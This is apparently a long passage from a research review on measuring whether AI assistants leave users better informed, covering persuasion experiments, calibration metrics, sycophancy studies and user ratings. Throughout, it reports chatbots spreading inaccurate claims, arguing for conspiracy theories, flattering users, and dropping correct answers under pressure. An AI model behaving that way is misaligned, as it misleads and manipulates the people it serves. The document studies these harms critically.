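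Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points. With that combination, the AI made 22.5 factual claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average condition. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

The falsehoods may have been a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. The number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction only slightly increased the share of false claims. The conspiracy experiments are also consistent with this explanation, because Gemini's share of false claims was more than twice Claude's,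 but Gemini persuaded people less.

Persuasion and accuracy don't always trade off. Among open models of different sizes given the same chat training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations made claims more accurate without a detectable change in persuasion.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,306 people in the United States talked to a bot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president. The conversations left the two groups 2.9 points further apart on a 100-point scale of preference between the candidates. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland produced gaps of about ten points. These figures compare one candidate's bot with the rival's, so they aren't directly comparable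 with Hackenburg and colleagues' effects, which are measured against a control group.

Facts mattered here too, since the gap shrank from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland when the researchers told the bots to avoid facts and evidence. The researchers had also told the bots to remain truthful. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on both political studies, reports that most of the bots' claims were accurate, but that those supporting right-leaning candidates were substantially less so in all three countries.

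Those accuracy ratings should be treated with some caution, because the automated fact-checker didn't always distinguish false statements from one-sided ones. In examples published by Lin and colleagues, it gave zero out of 100 to a passage praising Harris's transparency and another praising Trump's integrity, partly because both were biased. Some of the measured difference could therefore reflect how the bots expressed opinions.

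Neither study can show whether voters became better informed, because checking a bot's claims doesn't reveal which ones voters believed. A researcher could measure gains in accuracy in the same experiment by also asking voters about facts the bots discussed, such as what a candidate had promised on healthcare.

### When a conversation weakens a belief

Some persuasion makes people less certain of a view without making them switch sides. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which 1,968 people talked with GPT-4. The researchers told the model to strengthen the person's view on an issue such as housing or immigration, weaken it, or talk about something non-political. Conversations meant to weaken a view reduced people's confidence in it for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that the model could strengthen views.

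This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, where models readily increased belief, possibly because those participants had to begin between 25 and 75 on the scale. That left them plenty of room to move up, while people who already hold firm political opinions have less.

Lowering people's confidence makes their beliefs more accurate only if they were overconfident. Suppose people who are 90% sure of various factual claims become 70% sure after a conversation. If 70% of the claims are true, their average Brier loss falls from 0.25 to 0.21. If 90% are true, their original confidence was justified, and their loss rises from 0.09 to 0.13. Lowering confidence can therefore appear to reduce polarisation while making well-informed people less accurate.

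### Influence without false statements

David Rand, a senior author of both political studies, warned in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". The conspiracy experiments support this. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, a standard GPT-4o arguing for a conspiracy theory still raised belief in it by 11.5 points.

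AI-generated text can also influence people when nobody has asked the model to persuade them. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Participants read summaries either from Wikipedia or by GPT-4o, whose summaries were its default version or had a liberal or conservative framing. All the summaries were factually accurate. The researchers then scored readers' opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

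People who read the default summaries gave answers 0.10 points (0.14 standard deviations) more liberal than people who read Wikipedia. The liberal framing moved opinions 0.21 points in the liberal direction, and the conservative framing moved them 0.11 points in the conservative direction. The effect of the default version is the most interesting because it came from a request for an ordinary summary, but it is also less certain. It was not significant among liberal, moderate or conservative readers when each group was analyzed separately.

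The experiment shows that the text influenced readers' opinions, but not that it made their beliefs less accurate. Wikipedia's version is a useful point of comparison, but it isn't a neutral truth. An opinion about strikes also can't be scored for accuracy. Shu and colleagues would have needed to ask readers about the events themselves, such as why the workers stopped work and how the strike ended, to find out whether either version had given them false beliefs.

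### Warning people about bias

Warning people that a chatbot is biased can stop them from learning something true. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested such warnings on 2,144 Americans who disagreed with the consensus among academic economists on at least one of six topics. Some thought, for example, that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control had benefits that economists dispute. GPT-4.1, instructed to remain truthful, tried to change their minds in three rounds of messages.

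Before the conversation, some participants saw a blank screen, while others read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed. The strongest warning added a picture of OpenAI's founder Sam Altman with a politician from that party. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 points with the strongest warning, a 28% smaller correction (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). Among people who had strongly agreed with the misconception, 34% reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22% with the strongest warning.

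People who saw the strongest warning stayed engaged in the conversation, writing more and arguing back more. That might have helped them resist a misleading bot, but this one was defending the expert consensus. The warning also did not depend on whether the bot was right, since Democrats and Republicans received opposite accounts of the same model's bias.

A simple calculation shows when a warning like this would help. Suppose again that everyone starts at 50% and the bot moves them 12 points, and that a warning reduces all movement by 28%, to about 8.6 points. The benefit depends on how often the bot is right:

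| How often the bot is right | Reduction in Brier loss without a warning | Reduction with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.014 | −0.007 |
| 60% | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 90% | 0.082 | 0.062 |

The warning halves the harm from a bot that is no more accurate than chance, makes almost no difference if the bot is right 60% of the time, and removes about a quarter of the benefit of a reliable one. A warning is therefore more useful if it is specific to the subject, such as a notice that the assistant often gets drug doses wrong but is reliable on drug names. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments were even more specific. They rebutted particular false claims, which helps explain how they could reverse false beliefs and leave accurate ones in place.

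It is also hard to predict how strongly people will respond to a warning. The warning banner in Ibrahim and colleagues' study of personal conflicts made people trust a flattering bot slightly less but didn't reliably reduce its influence. A warning that invokes a rival political party may make people resist more than one about flattery, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure.

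### Reporting movement and direction together

A single figure for belief change can't show both how persuasive a bot is and whether it informs people. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting the results for true and false positions separately. Here are the results for the bot at the start of this section, with everyone beginning at a credence of 0.5:

| | Bot argues for a true position | Bot argues for a false position | All conversations |
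|---|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Movement towards the bot's position | +12 points | +12 points | +12 points |
| Movement towards the truth | +12 points | −12 points | +2.4 points |
| Change in Brier loss | −0.106 | +0.134 | −0.010 |

A bot may be more persuasive when it is right. If it moves people T points towards true positions and F points towards false ones, and a share q of the positions it argues for are true, people move qT − (1 − q)F points towards the truth on average.

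If q is 0.6, the results from the conspiracy experiments imply that standard GPT-4o would move people 3.0 points towards the truth on average, and GPT-4o with the accuracy instruction would move them 4.8. The instruction makes the model less persuasive on both sides but increases the average gain, because it reduces F much more than T.

To estimate q, the share of answers in which the assistant takes the correct side, researchers need to check a sample of its answers from ordinary use. An experiment that assigns sides at random can't provide this estimate because the researcher decides how often the bot defends a falsehood, whereas an assistant answering real questions is usually not assigned a side.

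For questions such as whom to vote for, researchers can report only how far users moved towards the bot's position, and should describe this as influence on opinions.

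## Measuring confidence and beliefs about oneself

An assistant can give someone a correct answer and still leave them too sure of it. Confidence matters because it affects what people do next. Someone who is 70% sure that two medicines are safe to take together may ring a pharmacist, while someone who is 95% sure probably won't. Calibration is the match between confidence and correctness. A well-calibrated person is right about 70% of the time when they are 70% confident.

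A single answer can't show whether someone is well calibrated, because it is simply right or wrong. Researchers therefore sort many answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. Suppose people give 100 answers to questions about medicines:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
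| 50–69% | 40 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 70–89% | 40 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 20 | 95% | 75% | 20 points |

The most common summary, the expected calibration error, is the average gap, with each group weighted by its share of the answers. Here it is 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 10 percentage points. It doesn't show the direction of each gap, so researchers also need to say whether people were overconfident or underconfident.

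Small groups of answers make the figure unreliable. With only 20 answers, the share of correct answers typically varies by about ten points through luck, so even the 20-point gap in the top group is weak evidence. Researchers often pool answers from many people to get larger groups, but pooling can hide errors. If one person is right 95% of the time when 80% confident and another is right only 65% of the time, their pooled answers look perfectly calibrated.

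### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score already includes calibration. By the same algebra that shows why honest reports score best, people who state a confidence of c and get a share a of their answers right have an average loss of

(c − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first term measures calibration error and is zero when confidence equals the proportion of answers that are correct. The second is the loss that would remain even with perfect calibration. When confidence varies, researchers calculate both terms for each confidence level and average them across all answers.

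Suppose people are 70% confident and 60% right before using an assistant, and 90% confident and 70% right afterwards:

| | Calibration part | Remaining loss | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.25 |
| After | (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0.25 |

The extra correct answers reduce the loss by 0.03, and the extra overconfidence adds 0.03 back. If people's confidence had stayed at 70%, their loss would have fallen to 0.21. If it had risen to 95%, their loss would have been 0.27, higher than before they used the assistant.

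Users can be better or worse off even though the total is unchanged. A student who has to choose an exam answer is better off because more of the answers are right, but a patient who could have rung the pharmacist may be worse off, because being 90% confident makes the call seem unnecessary. Researchers should therefore report both parts as well as the total.

Calibration alone is a poor target, though. Someone who knows that they usually get 70% of questions right can say "70%" every time and be perfectly calibrated without knowing which answers to check. Their Brier loss is 0.21. Another person is also right 70% of the time overall, but says "90%" for half the questions and "50%" for the rest, and is right at exactly those rates. This person is also perfectly calibrated, but has a loss of only 0.17 and knows which answers to look up.

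The usual measure of this ability is the area under the curve (AUC). It is the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The person who always says "70%" has an AUC of 0.5, and the other person has an AUC of about 0.74.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that language models can be good at estimating their average error rate and still be poor at picking out which answers are wrong. In the studies it reviews, the AUC of models' confidence on realistic factual questions is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In one of its examples, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold over half of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5%.

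### What users think the assistant knows

Users usually see only the text of an answer, so they must guess from the wording how reliable it is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared these guesses with the models' internal confidence, the probability a model assigns to its own answer. They showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to exam or trivia questions. Each participant read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each was correct.

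With the models' ordinary explanations, people could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. People also tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. That overestimate may be smaller in everyday use, because the researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right, so someone who expected an assistant's usual accuracy would look overconfident on these questions.

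In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how they expressed uncertainty. Participants were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those that began "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised their confidence but didn't help them spot errors. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation, only a statement of how sure the model was.

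Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence should therefore help. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings where the two matched, and both calibration and AUC improved. But participants' own answers to the exam questions became no more accurate, because they rarely knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right only 33% of the time. In real life, a user who sees that an answer is doubtful can look it up, so the benefit could be larger.

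The experiment measured people's confidence in the assistant's answers and compared it with whether those answers were correct. It had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the explanations made people's own beliefs more or less accurate.

### Estimating one's own score

People can also be wrong about how well they did with an assistant's help. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and asked them afterwards how many they had solved. In the first study, 246 people used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) on every problem. On average, they solved 13.0 and thought they had solved 16.5.

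The researchers compared them with 3,543 people who had done the same problems without AI in an earlier study by other researchers, and estimated that the AI users were about twice as biased. But the two groups took part years apart and answered slightly different questions about their scores. For the second study, the researchers recruited their own comparison group and offered everyone a small bonus for an accurate estimate:

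| | Problems solved | Problems people thought they had solved | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People overestimated their scores by almost the same amount with and without AI. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was also about the same (AUC 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without). *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, the announcement of the work by the Finnish research institute HIIT, therefore has a misleading title. The second study shows that people overestimate their performance when they use AI, but not that AI is the cause.

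In a rough calculation, the AI users even get a better Brier score. If each group were one person with the same confidence in every answer, the calibration part would be about 0.04 for both. The total loss would be 0.26 with ChatGPT and 0.29 without, because the AI users got more answers right.

The researchers removed 43 of the 250 people in the group without AI but only five of the 250 in the ChatGPT group, mostly for finishing too quickly. Careless participants might have overestimated their scores by more or less than the others, so this uneven removal makes the similarity between the groups less certain.

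The result also depends on the model. ChatGPT alone solved 13.65 problems on average, so most of the participants' overestimate was an overestimate of ChatGPT. With a newer model that solved all 20, the same guess of 17 would be an underestimate.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports a similar comparison with 704 people, who predicted their scores on a six-question final test. People in every group underestimated themselves, by 0.93 questions in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with an ordinary AI assistant. The differences among the five groups could have been due to chance.

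These findings seem to conflict with *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), which concludes that heavy or unreflective AI use makes people worse at monitoring themselves and judging their own confidence. However, the review was designed to collect negative effects, so it isn't a balanced sample of the evidence. It also concerns heavy use, which neither experiment tested.

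### When a belief about oneself has a right answer

A test score is the easiest ground truth for a belief about oneself, but the test has to measure what the belief is about. "I solved 17 problems with ChatGPT" is a belief about the person and the chatbot together, so a high score doesn't show that the person can reason well alone. Fernandes and colleagues' first group guessed that they would have solved 11.6 problems without AI, about two more than people without AI solved in either study. To check each person's guess, the researchers would have had to give that person similar problems without ChatGPT.

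Researchers can also check how accurately people rank themselves. After the first study, participants thought on average that they had done better than 69% of the others. The true average is about 50%, so they overestimated their rank by about 19 percentage points on average. This check works because everyone took the same test and compared themselves with the same people.

A claim such as "I am more empathetic than average" is harder to score. One person may think empathy means noticing that a friend is upset, and another may think it means bringing them dinner. Both could be above average by their own standard. Most people can also be above average if a few are far below it, so it is better to ask people what percentage of a particular group they outrank.

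Researchers can ask outsiders who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. Suppose a woman skips her brother's birthday because he forgot hers. Readers of her account could judge whether she behaved badly, but they would know only her side, and their verdict would reflect their own values. A panel that heard from both siblings would be better informed, though its members might still disagree about how much siblings owe each other.

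Asking the woman to predict the panel's verdict is one way to avoid treating its values as the truth. "Most people who heard both sides would say I was in the right" is true or false regardless of the answer to the moral question. Her belief that her brother wasn't hurt is also true or false, and he may be willing to say which. But whether fairness or forgiveness should matter more to her is a value judgment with no ground truth.

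### Certainty after a sycophantic conversation

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people talked to chatbots about four political topics. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and made them more certain of those views, while conversations with disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

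The main comparison was therefore with a chatbot that challenged people. According to the Particle.news summary *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*, the sycophantic chatbots also made people's views more extreme and more certain than did chatbots without special instructions or a control group. The summary is unreliable on the details, since it also reports that disagreeable chatbots did not make views less extreme, which contradicts the researchers' abstract.

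The political results of Rathje and colleagues don't establish the "overconfidence" in their paper's title. They measured how certain people were, but people are overconfident only if their certainty exceeds how often they are right, and many political attitudes have no right answer.

People's ratings of themselves are better evidence of error. People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbots were more inclined to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Because people were assigned at random, the groups should be equally intelligent and empathetic on average, and a brief chat about politics is unlikely to change that. If one group ranks itself higher on average than the other, at least one of them must be wrong. If both rank themselves above more than half of people like themselves, the group with the higher ranking is further from the truth. This assumes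 that the chat didn't change what people meant by words like "empathy".

The researchers also tried to separate the effects of flattery from those of information. One-sided facts explained the changes in certainty and extremity, and validation explained how much people enjoyed the conversation. Similarly, in Batista and Griffiths' number-rule experiment, the choice of examples mattered more than praise. Removing the compliments but leaving the one-sided facts might therefore make the chatbot less enjoyable without making its users less certain.

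### Being in the right

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied beliefs about personal conflicts in two experiments with 1,604 people. They added a third experiment to the version published in *Science* under the same title (2026), bringing the total to 2,405 people.

The researchers first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

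In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum. They read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it, then rated how far they were in the right on a scale from 1 to 7. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an affirming or disapproving chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The table shows how the people who got affirmation differed from those who got disapproval:

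| | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | +2.04 points | −1.45 points |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 points | −1.03 points |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 points | −0.49 points |

Repairing the relationship included apologising, taking steps to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote messages to the other person. Of those who got disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got affirmation. A warm tone did not significantly change people's judgments of the conflict, and neither did believing that a human had written the reply.

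Every participant got either affirmation or disapproval, so these experiments can't show how much of the difference came from each. If people had rated themselves at 5 before a real conversation, affirmation might have left their rating unchanged while disapproval lowered it to 4. Cheng and colleagues considered using neutral replies as a baseline but found that people often took them as approval. A group that wrote about the conflict without receiving a reply would avoid that problem.

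The imagined conflicts do have an outside verdict, because the forum's readers had decided that the person was in the wrong. In the first of these experiments, the reported differences imply average ratings of about 5.3 after affirmation and 3.3 after disapproval. The average after affirmation was therefore on the opposite side of the scale's midpoint from the readers' verdict, while the average after disapproval was on the same side.

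If readers' verdicts are a fair standard, that is some evidence about accuracy. But it doesn't show that the disapproving reply improved people's judgment, because all four people were in the wrong, and a chatbot that criticised everyone would have agreed with every verdict.

No independent party judged who was right in the real conflicts. Random assignment again implies that the two groups were equally in the right on average, so a difference of 1.04 points means that at least one group misjudged itself, as far as the question has a right answer. It doesn't show which one, because the affirming chatbot might have excused bad behaviour or the disapproving one might have made blameless people feel guilty. Willingness to apologise doesn't show which group was mistaken either, since people who have done nothing wrong sometimes apologise to keep the peace or because they are pressured to.

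People who were affirmed also said they were more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. The difference was 0.61 points on the seven-point scale after a real conflict and 0.83 in the first experiment with imagined conflicts, or about 13% both times. Conlon and Schwardmann found no preference for extra sycophancy, but they compared a very sycophantic assistant with an ordinary one, mostly on impersonal tasks. Cheng and colleagues' participants may have been avoiding criticism as much as seeking praise.

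## Testing whether user ratings track accuracy

Developers can collect thumbs-up ratings at almost no cost, but they need a controlled experiment to measure how much an assistant improves the accuracy of users' beliefs. They could skip most of that work if users gave higher ratings to the versions of an assistant that leave them better informed.

Ratings are most likely to track accuracy when users can quickly check an answer. For example, a user can test a spreadsheet formula before rating it. Ratings are less likely to track accuracy when an answer is hard to check or pleasant to believe. According to Stanford University's (2026) summary of Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts, people became more convinced that they were right and still preferred the agreeable AI.

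### Comparing versions instead of conversations

To test whether ratings can stand in for accuracy, a researcher randomly assigns users to different versions of an assistant, measures both their ratings and how much more accurate their beliefs become, and checks whether the two measures rank the versions in the same order. Using more than two versions helps because two rankings would match by chance half the time with two versions, but only 1 time in 24 with four.

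It is tempting to skip the random assignment and simply check whether people learned more in the conversations they rated higher. That can give the wrong answer. In this invented example, half the users get a frank version of an assistant and half get a flattering one, and half of each group ask an easy question:

| | Easy question | Hard question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank version: rating out of 5 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
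| Frank version: fall in Brier loss | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Flattering version: rating out of 5 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Flattering version: fall in Brier loss | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Across all the conversations, ratings and learning have a correlation of about 0.66, because easy questions leave people both happier and better informed whichever version they use. But a developer chooses only the version, not the questions, and picking the higher-rated version would halve how much users learn.

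A weak correlation can be just as misleading. Some people give everything five stars and others never do, which weakens the correlation between individuals' ratings and what they learned. Random assignment spreads both kinds of people evenly across the versions, so the average ratings could still rank the versions correctly.

If a test shows that user ratings track accuracy, the result applies only to the kind of change the researcher tested. For example, users might reliably give higher ratings to a version of an assistant that makes fewer arithmetic mistakes, but lower ratings to one that corrects more of the users' own mistakes.

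Costello and colleagues came close to testing whether ratings track accuracy in their conspiracy experiments. They randomly assigned the bot to argue for or against a conspiracy theory, and recorded both people's beliefs and their ratings of the bot. Whether people rated the misleading bot higher seemed to depend on the model, so ratings would have been an unreliable substitute for measuring beliefs.

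### Four versions of one model

Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They told one to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. They gave the default version no extra instructions.

They first tested the versions without human participants. The model answered questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to test for common misconceptions, while a simulated user repeatedly argued for a different answer. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default. On exam questions with no user pushing back, all four versions got 53% or 54% right, so the instructions had changed how the model responded to pressure but had little effect on its knowledge.

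The simulated user argued for wrong answers, so a version that never changed its answer would also have done well. The test therefore can't show whether the accuracy-first version would accept a correction when the user was right, although Naveed and Fain had told it to reconsider if given a good reason.

In the first user study, 200 people each used one of the versions to discuss three proposals: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. In the second, 198 other people drafted two emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them using the assistant's feedback. Another language model graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which version had given the feedback.

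| Version | Right answer after pressure | Satisfaction, compared with the accuracy-first version | Average improvement in email grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | 0.34 |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 | 0.24 |

The satisfaction ratings come from the policy discussions and use a five-point scale. People were clearly less satisfied with the accuracy-first version than with any of the others. They also found it less respectful, by 0.7 to 0.8 points, and trusted it about half a point less than the default.

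People preferred each of the other three versions to the accuracy-first version, even though all three were less accurate. The differences in satisfaction among those three could be due to chance, although their accuracy under pressure ranged from 8.7% to 59.6%. A developer choosing by satisfaction would have rejected the most accurate version and had little basis for choosing among the rest.

However, Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. The participants discussed whether a four-day week should become standard, a question with no correct answer, and did not see the model answer the TruthfulQA questions. They may never have seen a version of the model abandon a correct claim, so they may have had no chance to judge it for doing so. The instructions that made the model more accurate under pressure also made it less popular, but the results do not show that people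 preferred to be misinformed.

The study's closest measure of beliefs was how confident people said they were in their opinions. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% of those with the default, but the evidence for a difference among the four versions became borderline after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Without a right answer, nobody can tell whether the people who lost confidence had been overconfident. The versions didn't differ detectably in how often people changed their opinions.

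The emails could be judged against a standard of quality, and the accuracy-first version neither harmed nor detectably improved them. People who used it added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with about nine for those who used the default, but the final grades were nearly the same. Almost two thirds of the participants described their written English as advanced, so many may have had little to gain from feedback on an email complaining about headphones.

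Other models besides this small one share the default version's weakness under pressure. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that researchers from UNESCO and University College London challenged 15 models on climate questions the models had answered correctly, and that all 15 gave up a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. Illingworth then tried similar pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations, and only one of the three gave way.

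### Enjoying a conversation and learning from it

User approval can be measured with different questions, and the choice of question can reverse the result. In October 2026, Braden Hall and William Hart published an experiment in *Computers in Human Behavior* in which 438 people each chose a romantic or relationship problem that was on their mind and discussed it with a chatbot that affirmed their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default behaviour. Lee (2026) describes the results in a Korean article, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose an AI that agrees").

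People liked the affirming chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thoughts in more depth. A developer relying on user ratings would therefore choose a different chatbot depending on whether users rated their enjoyment or how much they had learned.

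Hall and Hart didn't test what people had learned, so they can't show that the second question, though easy to ask, measures belief gain. Someone who leaves a conversation mistakenly believing that their partner is secretly planning to move out may feel they have learned a lot. Longer replies from users are also weak evidence of belief gain, since people have more to answer when a chatbot disputes what they say.

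The default chatbot affected people's enjoyment and depth of engagement in much the same way as the affirming one. Hall and Hart lean towards the view that chatbots have become agreeable because people like validation. Their experiment is consistent with that view but can't establish it, because they compared finished chatbots and didn't train any on users' reactions.

### Thumbs-up ratings in real Claude conversations

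Experiments use tasks that researchers have chosen, and people may behave differently when the problem and the assistant are their own. Sharma and colleagues, who defined situational disempowerment, looked for it in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Nobody read the conversations. Language models processed them in four stages:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
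2. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for three kinds of potential harm: a distorted picture of reality, value judgments handed over to the assistant, and personal decisions or actions handed over to it.
3. The same model wrote a short description of what the user and the assistant had done.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group for the researchers.

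The researchers checked the first two stages against human labels. The filter kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a rater who always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation except those that humans rated "severe".

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for a distorted picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would still mean 76,000 cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

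The assistant distorted reality more often by validating what the user already believed, or by being too precise about something nobody could know, than by inventing facts, which it seldom did. The distortions were most commonly about what another person was thinking or feeling. For example, an assistant that has read three text messages from a user's sister can't know that she is jealous, but it can easily agree that she is, and a fact-checker would have no source to check that claim against.

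Besides this potential for harm, the researchers found signs of actual harm: distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions, such as sending a message the assistant had written and then regretting it, in 0.018%. They found no sign of distorted value judgments. The true rates are probably higher, because a person who ends a friendship over a false suspicion may never return to the chat to mention it. But some of the users counted may have held their distorted beliefs before they talked to Claude.

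Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025, because the 1.5 million conversations couldn't show whether people approved of these answers. For each of the three kinds of harm, users gave a thumbs-up more often when the potential for harm was moderate or severe than they did in the sample as a whole. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it isn't simply the result of people who discuss relationships rating more generously than people who discuss software.

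Among conversations with signs of actual harm, the share of thumbs-up ratings was again above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had made a judgment or taken an action that didn't fit their own values. Apparently, ratings can reflect harm that users recognise, but not a false belief they still hold. Part of this contrast comes from the method, though, because the researchers often identified distorted judgments and actions by an expression of regret, and people who regret taking advice are unlikely to rate it highly.

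These comparisons are all between different conversations, so they have the same weakness as the invented example. Many of the worst conversations ran to dozens of exchanges. People who dislike an assistant usually leave before that, so long conversations will tend to get good ratings whatever the assistant says. No one knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, either.

Users also choose whether to leave feedback, and that choice alone can make flattering conversations receive a higher share of positive ratings. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied with ordinary conversations and 60% with flattering ones. After an ordinary conversation, 2% of both satisfied and dissatisfied users leave a rating, so 60% of the ratings are positive. After a flattering one, gratitude leads 4% of satisfied users to leave a rating, while the rate for dissatisfied users stays at 2%. Now 75%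 of the ratings are positive, even though users are no more satisfied.

The mix of people giving feedback can also change over time. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose during the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Claude may have become more agreeable, or users may have become more willing to discuss painful subjects. The researchers also raise the possibility that better models gave people fewer basic failures to complain about, so personal conversations made up a larger share of those rated.

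A developer's preference model doesn't necessarily share the bias in users' thumbs-up ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts intended to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected those scored highest by a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This selection did not much change the share of disempowering answers. That is better than the thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but the preference model also did little to discourage such answers. The language model that graded the answers was inconsistent, which could have hidden a modest effect in either direction.

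### Why more agreement doesn't always raise ratings

Users don't always prefer the most sycophantic assistant. In Naveed and Fain's study, the most sycophantic version was not the one users preferred, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked the more sycophantic assistant slightly less than the ordinary one. People also say they want something other than agreement. *Designed to Agree* describes a study in which respondents wished for more challenge and correction from AI, and Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value.

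Most of these results are consistent with approval rising as an assistant becomes less critical, then leveling off. Default assistants are already close to the point where it levels off. When people stated their view on a question with two possible answers, Naveed and Fain's default version agreed with them 72% to 80% of the time, whereas a neutral model would average 50%. When someone said they liked a poem or an argument, the default became more positive about it at least as often as the sycophantic versions did. The experiments that found a clear preference for agreement compared it with criticism or challenge, while those that found no such preference compared a lot of agreement with even more.

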